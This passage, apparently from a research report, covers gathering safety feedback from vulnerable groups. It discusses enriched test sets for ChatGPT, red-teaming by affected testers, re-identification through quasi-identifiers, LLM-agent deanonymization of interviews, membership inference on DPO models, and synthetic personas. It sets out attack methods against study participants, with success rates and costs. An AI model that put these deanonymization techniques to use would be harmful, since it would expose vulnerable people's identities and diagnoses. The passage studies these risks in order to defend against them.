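A failure rate measured on an enriched set says little about ordinary use until the developer weights it back. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is high-risk, and the test set has 500 high-risk and 500 ordinary conversations. The model fails on 50 of the high-risk ones and on none of the others, a raw failure rate of 5%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the developer multiplies each type's failure rate by its true share:

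0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.01%

or one conversation in 10,000. This is only a rough estimate, because finding no failures in 500 ordinary conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. But the test measures the 10% rate for high-risk conversations to within about 3 points, which a random sample of 1,000 could never do, since it would contain only one high-risk conversation on average. People in crisis face the 10% rate, so a decision about whether the model is safe for them should depend on that figure and not on the reassuring average.

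Weighting back works only if the developer knows how likely each type of case was to enter the test set. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and the error rates don't represent average use. Nobody knows how common such cases are, so the scores can't be weighted to give real-world rates. OpenAI estimated the change in real use separately, from ChatGPT conversations. The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the one that replaced it in October.

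| Type of conversation | Test score, August | Test score, October | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

For severe symptoms and emotional reliance, failures fell much more on the test than in real use. This is to be expected if OpenAI chose test cases that the old model had handled badly, because the test would then cover the old model's mistakes thoroughly and any new ones poorly. The improvement still seems real, because clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than with the older GPT-4o, although any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

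Developers should also keep some of the enriched cases out of training and use them for testing. Otherwise, a high score may mean only that the model has learned those particular cases.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

An independent test in 2026 shows how much a single score can hide. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, had testers pose as teenagers. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. This set was enriched, with a much higher proportion of such prompts than in teenagers' everyday use.

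On those 201 prompts, the share of responses that gave any resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor, fell from 77% to 74%. A change that small could easily be due to chance. But the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and results rose for some topics and fell for others.

| Topic | Named a hotline before the launch | Named a hotline after the launch |
|---|---|---|
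| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure depends on how many prompts the testers wrote for each topic. A test set with more prompts about drugs and fewer about depression could have shown an improvement, so the results for each topic are more informative.

Some responses improved after the launch. ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the 201 cases, up from 87%, and reviewers thought much of the advice was clinically sound. For example, it refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target. But only 13% of responses included a question, whereas nearly every response to these prompts had included one before the launch, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. If Kempermann and colleagues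 are right that advice becomes safer when a model has more information about the user, this drop is a serious loss.

The parental alerts show how hard it is to choose what to sample. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, and received no alerts. All four alerts in the test came from accounts that testers had used for weeks. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer, so the delay doesn't explain all the missing alerts.

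Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused the differences. It also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed.

In one of these tests, the tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask, "Which response do you prefer?" Had the teenager been real, any answer would have been preference data from a vulnerable user whose judgement was impaired. Developers who want ratings from vulnerable people should at least avoid collecting them during a crisis.

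### What affected testers add

Common Sense Media's testers worked from invented characters. Testers who belong to the affected group might know better what to ask and recognise harm that others miss. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on both points. In that study, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules, often by producing hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Another 286 people judged the results. Members of the targeted group conducted about half of the attacks on that group.

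Members of the group were no more successful than outsiders at attacking the chatbot, but they more often judged that it had broken the hate speech rule, in 50% of cases compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference was only 3 points and could be due to chance. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse a response because it included a disclaimer.

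Outsiders attacked just as well as group members did, perhaps because anyone can learn the common insults about a large group. Outsiders may know much less about how someone with anorexia hides what they are asking for, but *STAR* didn't test groups of that kind. Even for the groups it did test, *STAR* couldn't recruit enough non-binary people or Asian and Hispanic men.

Affected judges sometimes rate more favorably than others, as Black participants did for emotional awareness in Ali and colleagues' study. Including affected judges adds information that others lack, but a score alone captures little of it. Weidinger and colleagues asked both judges of each dialogue to explain their ratings. If the ratings were far apart, a third judge from the same group read the explanations and gave a separate rating with reasons. The developer kept all three ratings, so a minority objection stayed in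 the data. In 2026, Arzberger and colleagues tested an identity-based task that similarly draws out raters' reasons.

*STAR* also shows that attacking a model is a poor way to find out what goes wrong in everyday use. Weidinger and colleagues compared dialogues from three red-teaming projects with conversations that real users had flagged as bad. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, but only 0.4% to 1.3% of the red-teaming dialogues. Many vulnerable users come to harm while asking for ordinary advice, without trying to make the model misbehave.

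People from an affected group could therefore contribute most by writing innocent questions that lead to harmful answers and explaining what is wrong with those answers. Clinicians or others who know how such cases turn out could then use these explanations to judge which answers are safe. This approach needs fewer vulnerable people than a large preference dataset does, and it avoids rewarding a model for telling people in distress what they most want to hear.

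## How members of small groups can be re-identified

People who explain why an answer would endanger them usually have to describe their circumstances. Removing their names may not hide who they are, because a diagnosis, a job and a home town can together fit only one person. The smaller the group, the fewer people fit the description. An outsider can identify someone from the facts on a form, from what people wrote or from the trained model, and in each case the risk depends on how much of the group took part.

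### Ordinary facts in combination

A quasi-identifier is a fact that doesn't identify anyone on its own but can in combination with others. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), gender, date of birth and postcode are together enough to identify 63% to 87% of Americans. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, even in a dataset that covers only part of the population (*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*).

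PRISM's public files include ten facts about each participant: age bracket, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country of birth, and country of residence. An ID number links these facts to everything the participant wrote and rated.

Suppose a participant lives in a country of 4 million adults, 2,000 of whom come from the same distant country as she does. About 1,000 of those are women, 150 of the women are aged 55 to 64, and 12 of those are widows. She is the only one of the 12 who belongs to a particular minority religion. A neighbour or colleague probably knows all this about her, though a stranger may not.

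Protection is usually measured by k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a dataset to belong to at least k records. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out that replacing names with random IDs guarantees only a k of 1. In PRISM, 23 participants are each the only one from their country of birth. Kirk and colleagues also published participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion, which came in 264 and 137 different wordings respectively, many of which probably belong to only one person. But someone who is unique in the dataset may not be unique in the population, so an outsider who doesn't know who took part needs a combination that is rare in both to re-identify someone.

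A dataset with a high k can still reveal sensitive information about people. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 99% of Italians aged 50 to 55 have a high income. Someone who can't tell which record belongs to a particular 52-year-old Italian can still infer that this person probably has a high income. Similarly, if a developer builds a dataset entirely from people with anorexia, knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis, however large k is.

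### How oversampling changes the odds

Suppose a developer recruits 500 of the 5,000 members of a local community. An outsider who knows only that someone belongs to the community can then infer a 10% chance that the person took part. If the developer had recruited ten members, the chance would have been 0.2%.

But oversampling also makes each record less unusual. Suppose a woman shares her age bracket, gender and occupation with 19 other members of the community. If she was one of ten recruits, hers is almost certainly the only record with that combination, whereas if she was one of 500, about two other records match.

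Let f be the share of the community that took part and m the number of members who share her combination. If an outsider picks a matching record at random, the chance that it is hers is

(1 − (1 − f)^m) / m

This is the chance that at least one of the m people took part, divided by m because the record is equally likely to belong to any of them.

| | 10 recruits | 500 recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she took part | 0.2% | 10% |
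| Average number of matching records | 0.04 | 2 |
| Chance that an outsider finds her record | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Same chance, if the outsider knows she took part | 98% | 44% |

Recruiting 50 times as many people makes a stranger about 22 times as likely to find her record. If nobody else in the community shared her combination of traits, the chance would rise 50-fold, to 10%. Oversampling helps her only against someone who already knows she took part, such as a colleague who saw her do the task.

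*Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* models an attack in the opposite direction, from a record to a person. The sampling fraction does not affect this attack's chance of success. Twenty people fit the record, so a random guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right whether the developer recruited ten members or 500.

PRISM shows how uneven sampling fractions can be. Kirk and colleagues set quotas by region to stop a few countries from dominating the sample. They recruited 61 of the 310 workers fluent in English on their recruitment platform in Israel, and 386 of the 38,114 in the United States. Someone who knew that an acquaintance was in one of these pools could estimate the chance that the acquaintance took part at about 20% in Israel and 1% in the United States.

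The fraction matters even more to an attacker who searches a dataset for everyone on a long list. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, derive the share of such an attacker's claimed matches that are correct:

precision = fa / (fa + fb + (1 − f)c)

Here f is the share of people on the list who are in the dataset. The attacker matches a fraction a of those people to the right record and a fraction b to a wrong one. The attacker also wrongly matches a fraction c of the people on the list who aren't in the dataset. Suppose a is 50%, b is 5% and c is 2%. With ten recruits, 5% of the attacker's claims would be correct, compared with 68% with 500 recruits.

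A low sampling fraction doesn't protect everyone, though. Lermen and colleagues tested their attack by splitting Reddit users' histories in two and trying to match the halves. Even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The accounts it found were presumably the most distinctive.

A member's exposure also grows as more projects recruit from the same community. If ten developers each recruit a random tenth of the community, a member has a 65% chance of being in at least one dataset. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) warns that repeated participation in medical research makes it easier to link a person's records, especially in small or highly specific populations.

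### What people write

Before publishing PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, and a manual check found no personal identifiers in any of them. But participants had discussed workplace disputes and intimate relationships, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a risk of re-identification remains.

Language models can now piece such details together cheaply. Lermen and colleagues collected the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of them (67%). About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were easier to identify than most.

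Interviews are closer to what a developer would collect from a vulnerable group. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

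Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real interviewees, so such matches are hard to confirm. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) therefore used 822 artificial interviews generated from public information about real people. The five best of 15 AI set-ups identified the people behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. Even without web search, three open-weight models identified the people behind 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

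Wen and Li verified only 43 matches (3.4%) across all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. That may be an underestimate, since they used a small model and couldn't check the answers. But everyone in the artificial set had a public web page with details about them, and most raters from a vulnerable group won't have one. For a rater with little about them online, the risk from a stranger with a search engine is probably much closer to 3% than to 48%. The risk is higher for someone who campaigns, raises money or writes publicly about a rare disease.

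Attackers can also use the model's confidence to tell which guesses to trust. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only the names the model was highly confident about raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. When an agent had the right name in its search results but settled on a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Such mistakes can do harm too. If the records came from people with eating disorders, the person named would be wrongly identified as having one.

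The more someone writes, the easier they are to trace. Lermen and colleagues tried to match the same users across different film forums. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that Community Alignment includes many conversations per rater because they help researchers adapt models to individuals. A developer could instead recruit more members of a rare group and collect less from each, but that would raise the sampling fraction.

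An outsider may not need a person's name to do harm if they can infer that person's attributes. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier system that inferred personal attributes from online accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Deleting the demographic columns from a dataset may give little protection. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that seemingly innocuous survey answers can reveal raters' demographics. Repeated ratings may also reveal them, according to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026).

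### What a trained model reveals

A developer who never publishes any feedback data may still expose them by releasing a model. Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a method for preference data. It compares the tuned model's probabilities, π, with those of a reference model, π₀, which is usually the same model before preference training. For a record in which someone preferred answer A to answer B, the score is

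π(A)/π₀(A) − π(B)/π₀(B)

A high score suggests that the developer trained on that record, because doing so makes A likelier and B less likely.

The table shows the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Data | DPO | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
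| Mistral-7B | Answers to technical questions | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Answers to technical questions | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The difference makes sense, because in reinforcement learning only the reward model learns directly from people's comparisons. Feng and colleagues didn't attack a reward model, but a released one might well be as exposed as a DPO model. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a similar contrast on maths problems, where training on worked solutions left a much stronger trace than reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer.

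This attack is less worrying than the attacks on published text. The attacker must have the prompt, both answers, access to the model's probabilities, and a suitable reference model. A stranger would rarely have all of these, though a partner or parent who had seen the conversation might. The models tested were also small and are now old.

Small groups may face a higher risk than these averages suggest. Feng and colleagues' analysis implies that an attack works better when the model fits its training data too closely and when the dataset is smaller. A developer who trains a separate model on a rare group's few hundred comparisons, or gives each of them a very large weight, creates these conditions, though the experiments didn't test this.

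Some models also reproduce training data to people who have never seen it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that open models readily repeat material from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. A search for near-exact copies would have missed at least nine-tenths of that repeated material. The paper studied material used to teach skills such as maths and safe behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a model repeats a rater's personal story.

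### Harm to people who never took part

These attacks harm people who supplied data, or people whom an attacker mistakes for them. But a model trained on data from 500 members of a community can also learn to recognise the other 4,500, who never agreed to take part. It might learn how people with anorexia tend to ask about food, then infer from a question about soup that a user has the condition. This is a problem of group privacy. Deleting one participant's record won't prevent it, because the model can learn the same pattern from the other records.

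Such guesses also wrongly flag many people outside the group. Suppose a service has a million users, 2% of them in the group, and its model flags 80% of members and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 16,000 members and 49,000 other people. Members might have a condition exposed to anyone who shares their device, or face the kind of targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. The other people flagged will get answers meant for a group they don't belong to.

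Group privacy conflicts with one of the main reasons for collecting the data, which is to let the model answer members of a group differently from other users. The most defensible compromise seems to be for the model to use what users choose to say about themselves and not to guess at a diagnosis. Developers could test for such guesses before release. The model doesn't need to identify a user's group when one answer is safe for nearly everyone.

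Participants can consent only to risks to themselves, not to risks to others with the same condition. A patients' organisation could negotiate on behalf of the group, although not everyone with the condition will accept that it speaks for them.

### What protection costs

Pseudonyms hide names from a casual reader while keeping each person's records linked. The developer needs that link to count raters equally, find clusters of similar preferences and delete the records of someone who withdraws. But an attacker can use it to combine clues from many of a person's conversations. A developer who publishes data could keep the permanent IDs in-house and give each released conversation a new ID, but outside researchers could not then study individuals' preferences.

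**Coarser categories** raise k by merging people into larger groups, but the smallest groups are the first to lose their own label. To reach a k of 5 on religion alone, PRISM would have to merge its three Sikhs into "Other", and nobody could then use the data to learn what Sikhs want. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the ages 25, 27 and 63 all become "0 to 100", which is private but useless for analysis. It is better to keep the label that matters and generalize or omit the rest, for example by publishing religion without age or country. The three Sikhs would still have a k of only 3, so the developer would have to recruit at least two more.

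**Text scrubbing** usually means replacing names, places and organisations. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about self-harm, uses this method on personal disclosures, followed by a search for leftover identifiers. Wen and Li tested several kinds of scrubbing on 143 of their artificial interviews, using 12 AI attackers. Each interviewee in this sample had already been identified by at least one attacker, so the results show how much each kind of scrubbing helps, not how often people are identifiable.

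| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success rate of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.5% | 46% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.6% | 35% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% |

After ordinary masking, at least one attacker still identified 85% of the interviewees. Masking fails because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without any proper names. Even false details protected only 44 of the 143 interviews from every attacker. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

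The more effective ways of anonymizing data can also remove what the developer wanted to learn. If a rater with a rare disease asks what they can safely eat, their symptoms and medicines may identify them, but those details also determine which answer is safe. Changing the medicine could turn a good answer into a dangerous one that is still marked as preferred. For red-teaming, it would be safer to ask testers to write as an invented person from the start. They can change the job, family and town, and they know which facts about the illness have to stay.

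Restricting access limits who can see the data without removing detail. PRISM is public, though its terms forbid users from trying to identify participants. Those terms may deter an honest researcher but not a stalker, and Kirk and colleagues can't recall copies already downloaded. When Li reported the matches to Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had told them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants would therefore have to predict what future models will be able to link, which they cannot do. Li notes that the risk grows as models improve and more information about participants appears online.

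Wen and Li have not released their interviews, and they plan a hosted service where researchers can run tests under controlled access. This seems the best arrangement for sensitive red-teaming records because the text can stay intact, but it lets fewer outsiders check whether a developer has used a group's data well. Restricted access also does not protect against dishonest employees, a new owner of the company, or leaks from the trained model.

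## Whether proxy annotators or synthetic personas can answer for a group

A developer can spare vulnerable people the risk of exposure by using proxy annotators or synthetic personas in their place. A proxy annotator, such as a clinician, a carer or an ordinary rater, tries to judge as a member of the group would. A synthetic persona is a language model prompted to rate or converse as a described kind of person. Either can reduce the number of members a developer has to recruit, but the only way to tell how good a substitute is is to compare its answers with those of real members.

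### Outsiders who judge for a group

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to judge 6,822 machine-written social media posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts.

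That figure overstates how badly outsiders do, because members also disagree with one another. Krippendorff's alpha among members ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across groups. At that level of agreement, two panels of three members would, by a rough calculation, reach different verdicts on nearly a quarter of posts. Outsiders also did better than existing toxicity detectors. They matched the members' verdict on 72.5% of posts, while the detectors averaged 63.6% on a test sample.

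The direction of the outsiders' errors is more worrying because it followed a consistent pattern that chance would not produce. Outsiders tended to see harm that members did not in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to miss harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings with the same adjustment for every group, and needs ratings from each group's members to work out the right one.

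Even the direction of the error may depend on the question. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied people who estimated what percentage of a group would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had separately judged the same comments themselves. The estimates tended to be too low. Women were much worse at predicting men's judgements than men were, but men had less trouble predicting women's.

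Training might make outsiders better proxies. *Labeling in Their Shoes* (2025) reports that raters first primed to take another person's perspective agreed with experts about 10–20% more than ordinary raters did. But because the raters were compared with experts, the exercise may have taught them to think like experts rather than like the people affected.

Community organisations and campaigners know more about a group than a random outsider does. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes an earlier finding that amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label posts racist or sexist. It also repeats a warning that activists have their own biases. A campaigner for people with a rare disease may know its dangers very well but still have different preferences from a patient who has never joined a group.

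### What clinicians can judge

For *VEILED-SH*, the self-harm dataset, three clinicians and three peer supporters in Singapore independently labelled the same 30 messages. They recorded what the writer seemed to be going through, why the writer had sent the message, and how an AI system should respond. They could choose several labels for each message.

Agreement in the dataset was measured by dividing the number of labels two people both chose by the number that either chose. If one person picks "distress", "validate" and "advise", and another picks "distress", "validate" and "refer to someone else", they share two labels out of four and score 0.5. The average was 0.545 among the clinicians and 0.507 among the peer supporters. Agreement varied widely between questions. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

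| Judgement | Clinicians | Peer supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The writer is suicidal | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The writer is distressed, with no sign of self-harm | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| The AI should ask questions | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The AI should validate the writer's feelings | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| The AI should give advice | 0.35 | 0.07 |

These figures are rough because they come from so few people and messages, but the contrast is large. The practitioners agreed about who was in danger but often disagreed about what to do.

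*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* suggests, based on interviews, that mental health experts rated AI answers differently because they followed different but coherent clinical approaches. One passed almost any answer that avoided active harm. Another looked for answers that would help the person seek treatment, and a third rejected answers that made cultural assumptions without acknowledging them. If a developer averages such ratings, the result depends on which approaches the recruited clinicians follow.

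The 15 clinicians who rated simulated conversations for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, also disagreed often. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), two clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time on how well the chatbot had detected risk, and 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately.

Clinicians can judge whether an answer overlooks a suicide risk, but they can't learn from their training how it feels to the person who receives it. They don't see, for example, that the reader felt lectured and closed the app. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) collected ratings of answers to mental health questions from both therapists and members of the public. People could think highly of an AI answer and still be wary of trusting AI with such problems.

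Carers see more of daily life than clinicians do, but they have their own priorities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants* that carers and relatives of autistic people have sometimes pressed for medical treatment while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma.

A developer could therefore ask each group of annotators only the questions they can answer without guessing. For an answer about dieting, a clinician would judge whether the calorie target is dangerous for someone with anorexia. A person who has had the illness would judge whether the warning sounds like an accusation, and a carer might know what happened after similar advice. *VEILED-SH* can't show whether clinicians or peer supporters are closer to the views of people in distress, because the people who wrote the original posts did not take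 part.

### Predicting ratings from a short survey

If some members of a group have already rated answers, a developer can train a model to predict how other members would rate them. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried this in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using comments that five people had each rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. One model predicted which group a comment targeted. Another used raters' demographics and survey answers to predict how members of that group would score it.

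A model given only the comment predicted the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.76 points. Adding information about the raters reduced the error to 0.59. Errors were larger for comments that the group found at least somewhat offensive, where the same information reduced the error from 0.96 to 0.80. The system also sometimes misidentified the targeted groups, and got them exactly right for 58 of the 100 comments checked.

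Fleisig and colleagues then looked for ways to ask raters fewer personal questions. Knowing a rater's race, which kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem let the model predict individual ratings as well as the full set of demographics did. The error was 0.79 in both cases, compared with 0.88 for the comment alone. A developer could therefore avoid asking about sexual orientation or gender identity, at least for this task. But race is also sensitive, and the model did best, with an error of 0.69, when it had all the demographic and survey answers.

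The model learned from real members' ratings, so it can only extend the data a group has already supplied. Fleisig and colleagues say such predictions should not replace recruiting members of minority groups. They suggest using the predictions to find the comments on which more members' opinions would be most useful. That could spare a small group a lot of work, because its members would not have to rate answers on which they probably agree with everyone else.

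### How developers build and use personas

A persona can be as simple as an instruction to a language model to answer as "a blind woman in her sixties". More detailed personas include a job, an income, personality scores and a life story. To collect ratings, the developer shows the model two answers and asks which this person would prefer. To test a chatbot, the developer has the persona talk to it, as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated users. Professionals can write the profiles, as they did for *Safe for Whom?*, but a language model still has to predict what such a person would say.

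*Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of experiments that use synthetic personas, found that the personas generally failed to reflect real populations or the ways people use language models. Personas do have practical advantages, since they are cheap and involve no participant who could be harmed by a disturbing conversation or withdraw consent.

*Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) reports that psychotherapists rated artificial users with depression an average of 3.75 out of 7 for authenticity. The therapists recognised the symptoms and found the background stories quite realistic, but thought the users "too willing to accept suggestions". Real patients often reject every idea at first, so a chatbot tested only on cooperative patients will look safer than it is.

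VERA-MH's simulated users seemed more realistic, with a median rating of "mostly realistic", but their distress was sometimes too mild. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged how suicidal each simulated user seemed. In 71.6% of 208 ratings, they chose the risk level the designers had specified. In 53 of the other 59, they saw less risk than the designers had intended.

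The model that graded VERA-MH's conversations had a more serious fault. In the early test with 15 clinicians, it never rated the chatbot's behaviour "Actively Damaging", although clinicians did so 7% of the time. High average agreement can hide this kind of failure to recognise the worst answers. The model's ratings matched a clinician's 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question, so it seemed to agree with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

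### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang and colleagues argue that personas have two faults because of how language models learn. They call the first misportrayal. Most text doesn't state who wrote it, and when a text mentions that someone is blind, the writer is often a sighted person describing them. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore imitate how outsiders imagine blind people. They call the second flattening. Training also rewards the most likely wording, so a model tends to repeat a group's most typical opinion and lose the variety within the group.

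To test both, the researchers recruited 3,200 people from 16 identity groups and compared their written answers with those of four models from 2023. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then checked whether each persona's answer was more like those of the group's members or those of outsiders imitating them. They used six measures of similarity on each model, giving 24 comparisons per group on a question about what life was like for its members.

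The persona with impaired vision was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and the non-binary persona in 16. The highest count, 23, was for white people. The researchers suggest that white people rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. Misportrayal is therefore not limited to minorities, though it may harm them more. One persona with impaired vision began an answer about immigration by explaining that it could not see the crowds at the border, which few blind people would be likely to do.

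Flattening was more widespread. On nearly every measure, each model's answers varied less than those of the people it imitated. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4's 100 answers to a question usually fell into only three. Personas of non-binary people repeatedly mentioned others ignoring their pronouns, while real non-binary participants described more complicated experiences.

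The remedies helped only partly. Giving the model a name that suggested a Black man or woman, instead of stating the identity, usually brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote. This method can't be used for blindness, which a name can't suggest. Raising the model's randomness setting increased variety until the text became gibberish, and even then its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

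The faults mattered less for some uses. On rating tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the researchers found no misportrayal, because stating an identity hardly changed the answers. This also means that the persona added little. A developer who only wants a wide range of test conversations doesn't need demographic personas, because descriptions of random people, with details such as their pets and favourite meals, generally produced at least as much variety.

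*VEILED-SH* shows a milder kind of flattening when a model imitates one person. It built an automated profile of each of the six practitioners from that person's 30 labelled messages, then used the profiles to label more than 10,000 other messages. The profiles agreed with each other more than the people had. On whether to give advice, agreement was 0.07 among the peer supporters and 0.43 among their profiles, though the two figures come from different sets of messages.

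The choice of profile still made a large difference. GPT 5.6 Terra's answers met every requirement in one clinician's profile 77.7% of the time, but only 37.0% of the time for another's. Some profiles were more demanding, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the answers were worse. A single overall score would have hidden how much the results depended on which clinician the developer had imitated.

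### Tests against real raters

Those four models are now old, and Amin and colleagues make a good case that newer ones can do a narrower job well. They asked a model to estimate what share of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than to speak as a member of the group. For women's judgements, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average verdict of three to five women.

This is possible because a few people's votes are a noisy measure of a group's opinion, even though those people know their own minds perfectly. If a share p of the group would call a comment toxic, the expected squared error from averaging k members' votes is

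p(1 − p) / k

A model's squared error is b² + v, where b is its bias and v is the random variation in its estimates. The model is more accurate than a panel of voters when this sum is smaller than the voters' squared error. With four voters and an evenly divided group, the voters' squared error is 0.0625, or a typical error of 25 percentage points, so a model can match them without being very accurate. But a developer who wanted the same accuracy from real people on each of 10,000 answers would need 40,000 ratings, which a small group could hardly supply.

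The advantage shrinks for the groups that are hardest to recruit. In a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose as Amin and colleagues defined the group more narrowly, and it was generally higher for smaller racial groups. Some of the increase may come from the benchmark, since each conversation had little more than 100 raters and a narrow group's "true" opinion could be based on a handful of them. The toxicity task, for which the researchers recruited 97 non-binary participants, provides better evidence. People were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

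Letting a model reason at length before answering often made it a worse proxy, especially for non-binary people. The reasoning tended to shift from what the group would think to whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. A developer who assumes that longer reasoning makes a model a better proxy could end up with a worse one without noticing.

Describing a person to the model is no more dependable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that such a description could move a model's judgement away from the group's real view as easily as towards it, and both seem to happen. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared two small models' predictions with Americans' answers to the World Values Survey. Adding personal details did not consistently improve the predictions and sometimes made them noticeably worse for groups with few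 respondents.

The errors can be very large for minorities outside the countries that supply most training text. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) ran a test with Bangladeshi personas and found that people were right about 87% of the time overall, and at least 75% of the time for every persona. One model was right only 25% of the time for a supporter of the BNP, a major political party, and 26.7% of the time for a Buddhist.

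Larger models have trouble too. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how polite or offensive people of different backgrounds find a text. Persona prompts gave the least stable results of the methods tested and were often the worst. The oldest group, people aged 50 and over, was the hardest to predict, even though it is not an obscure group.

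### Five thousand villagers who share one author

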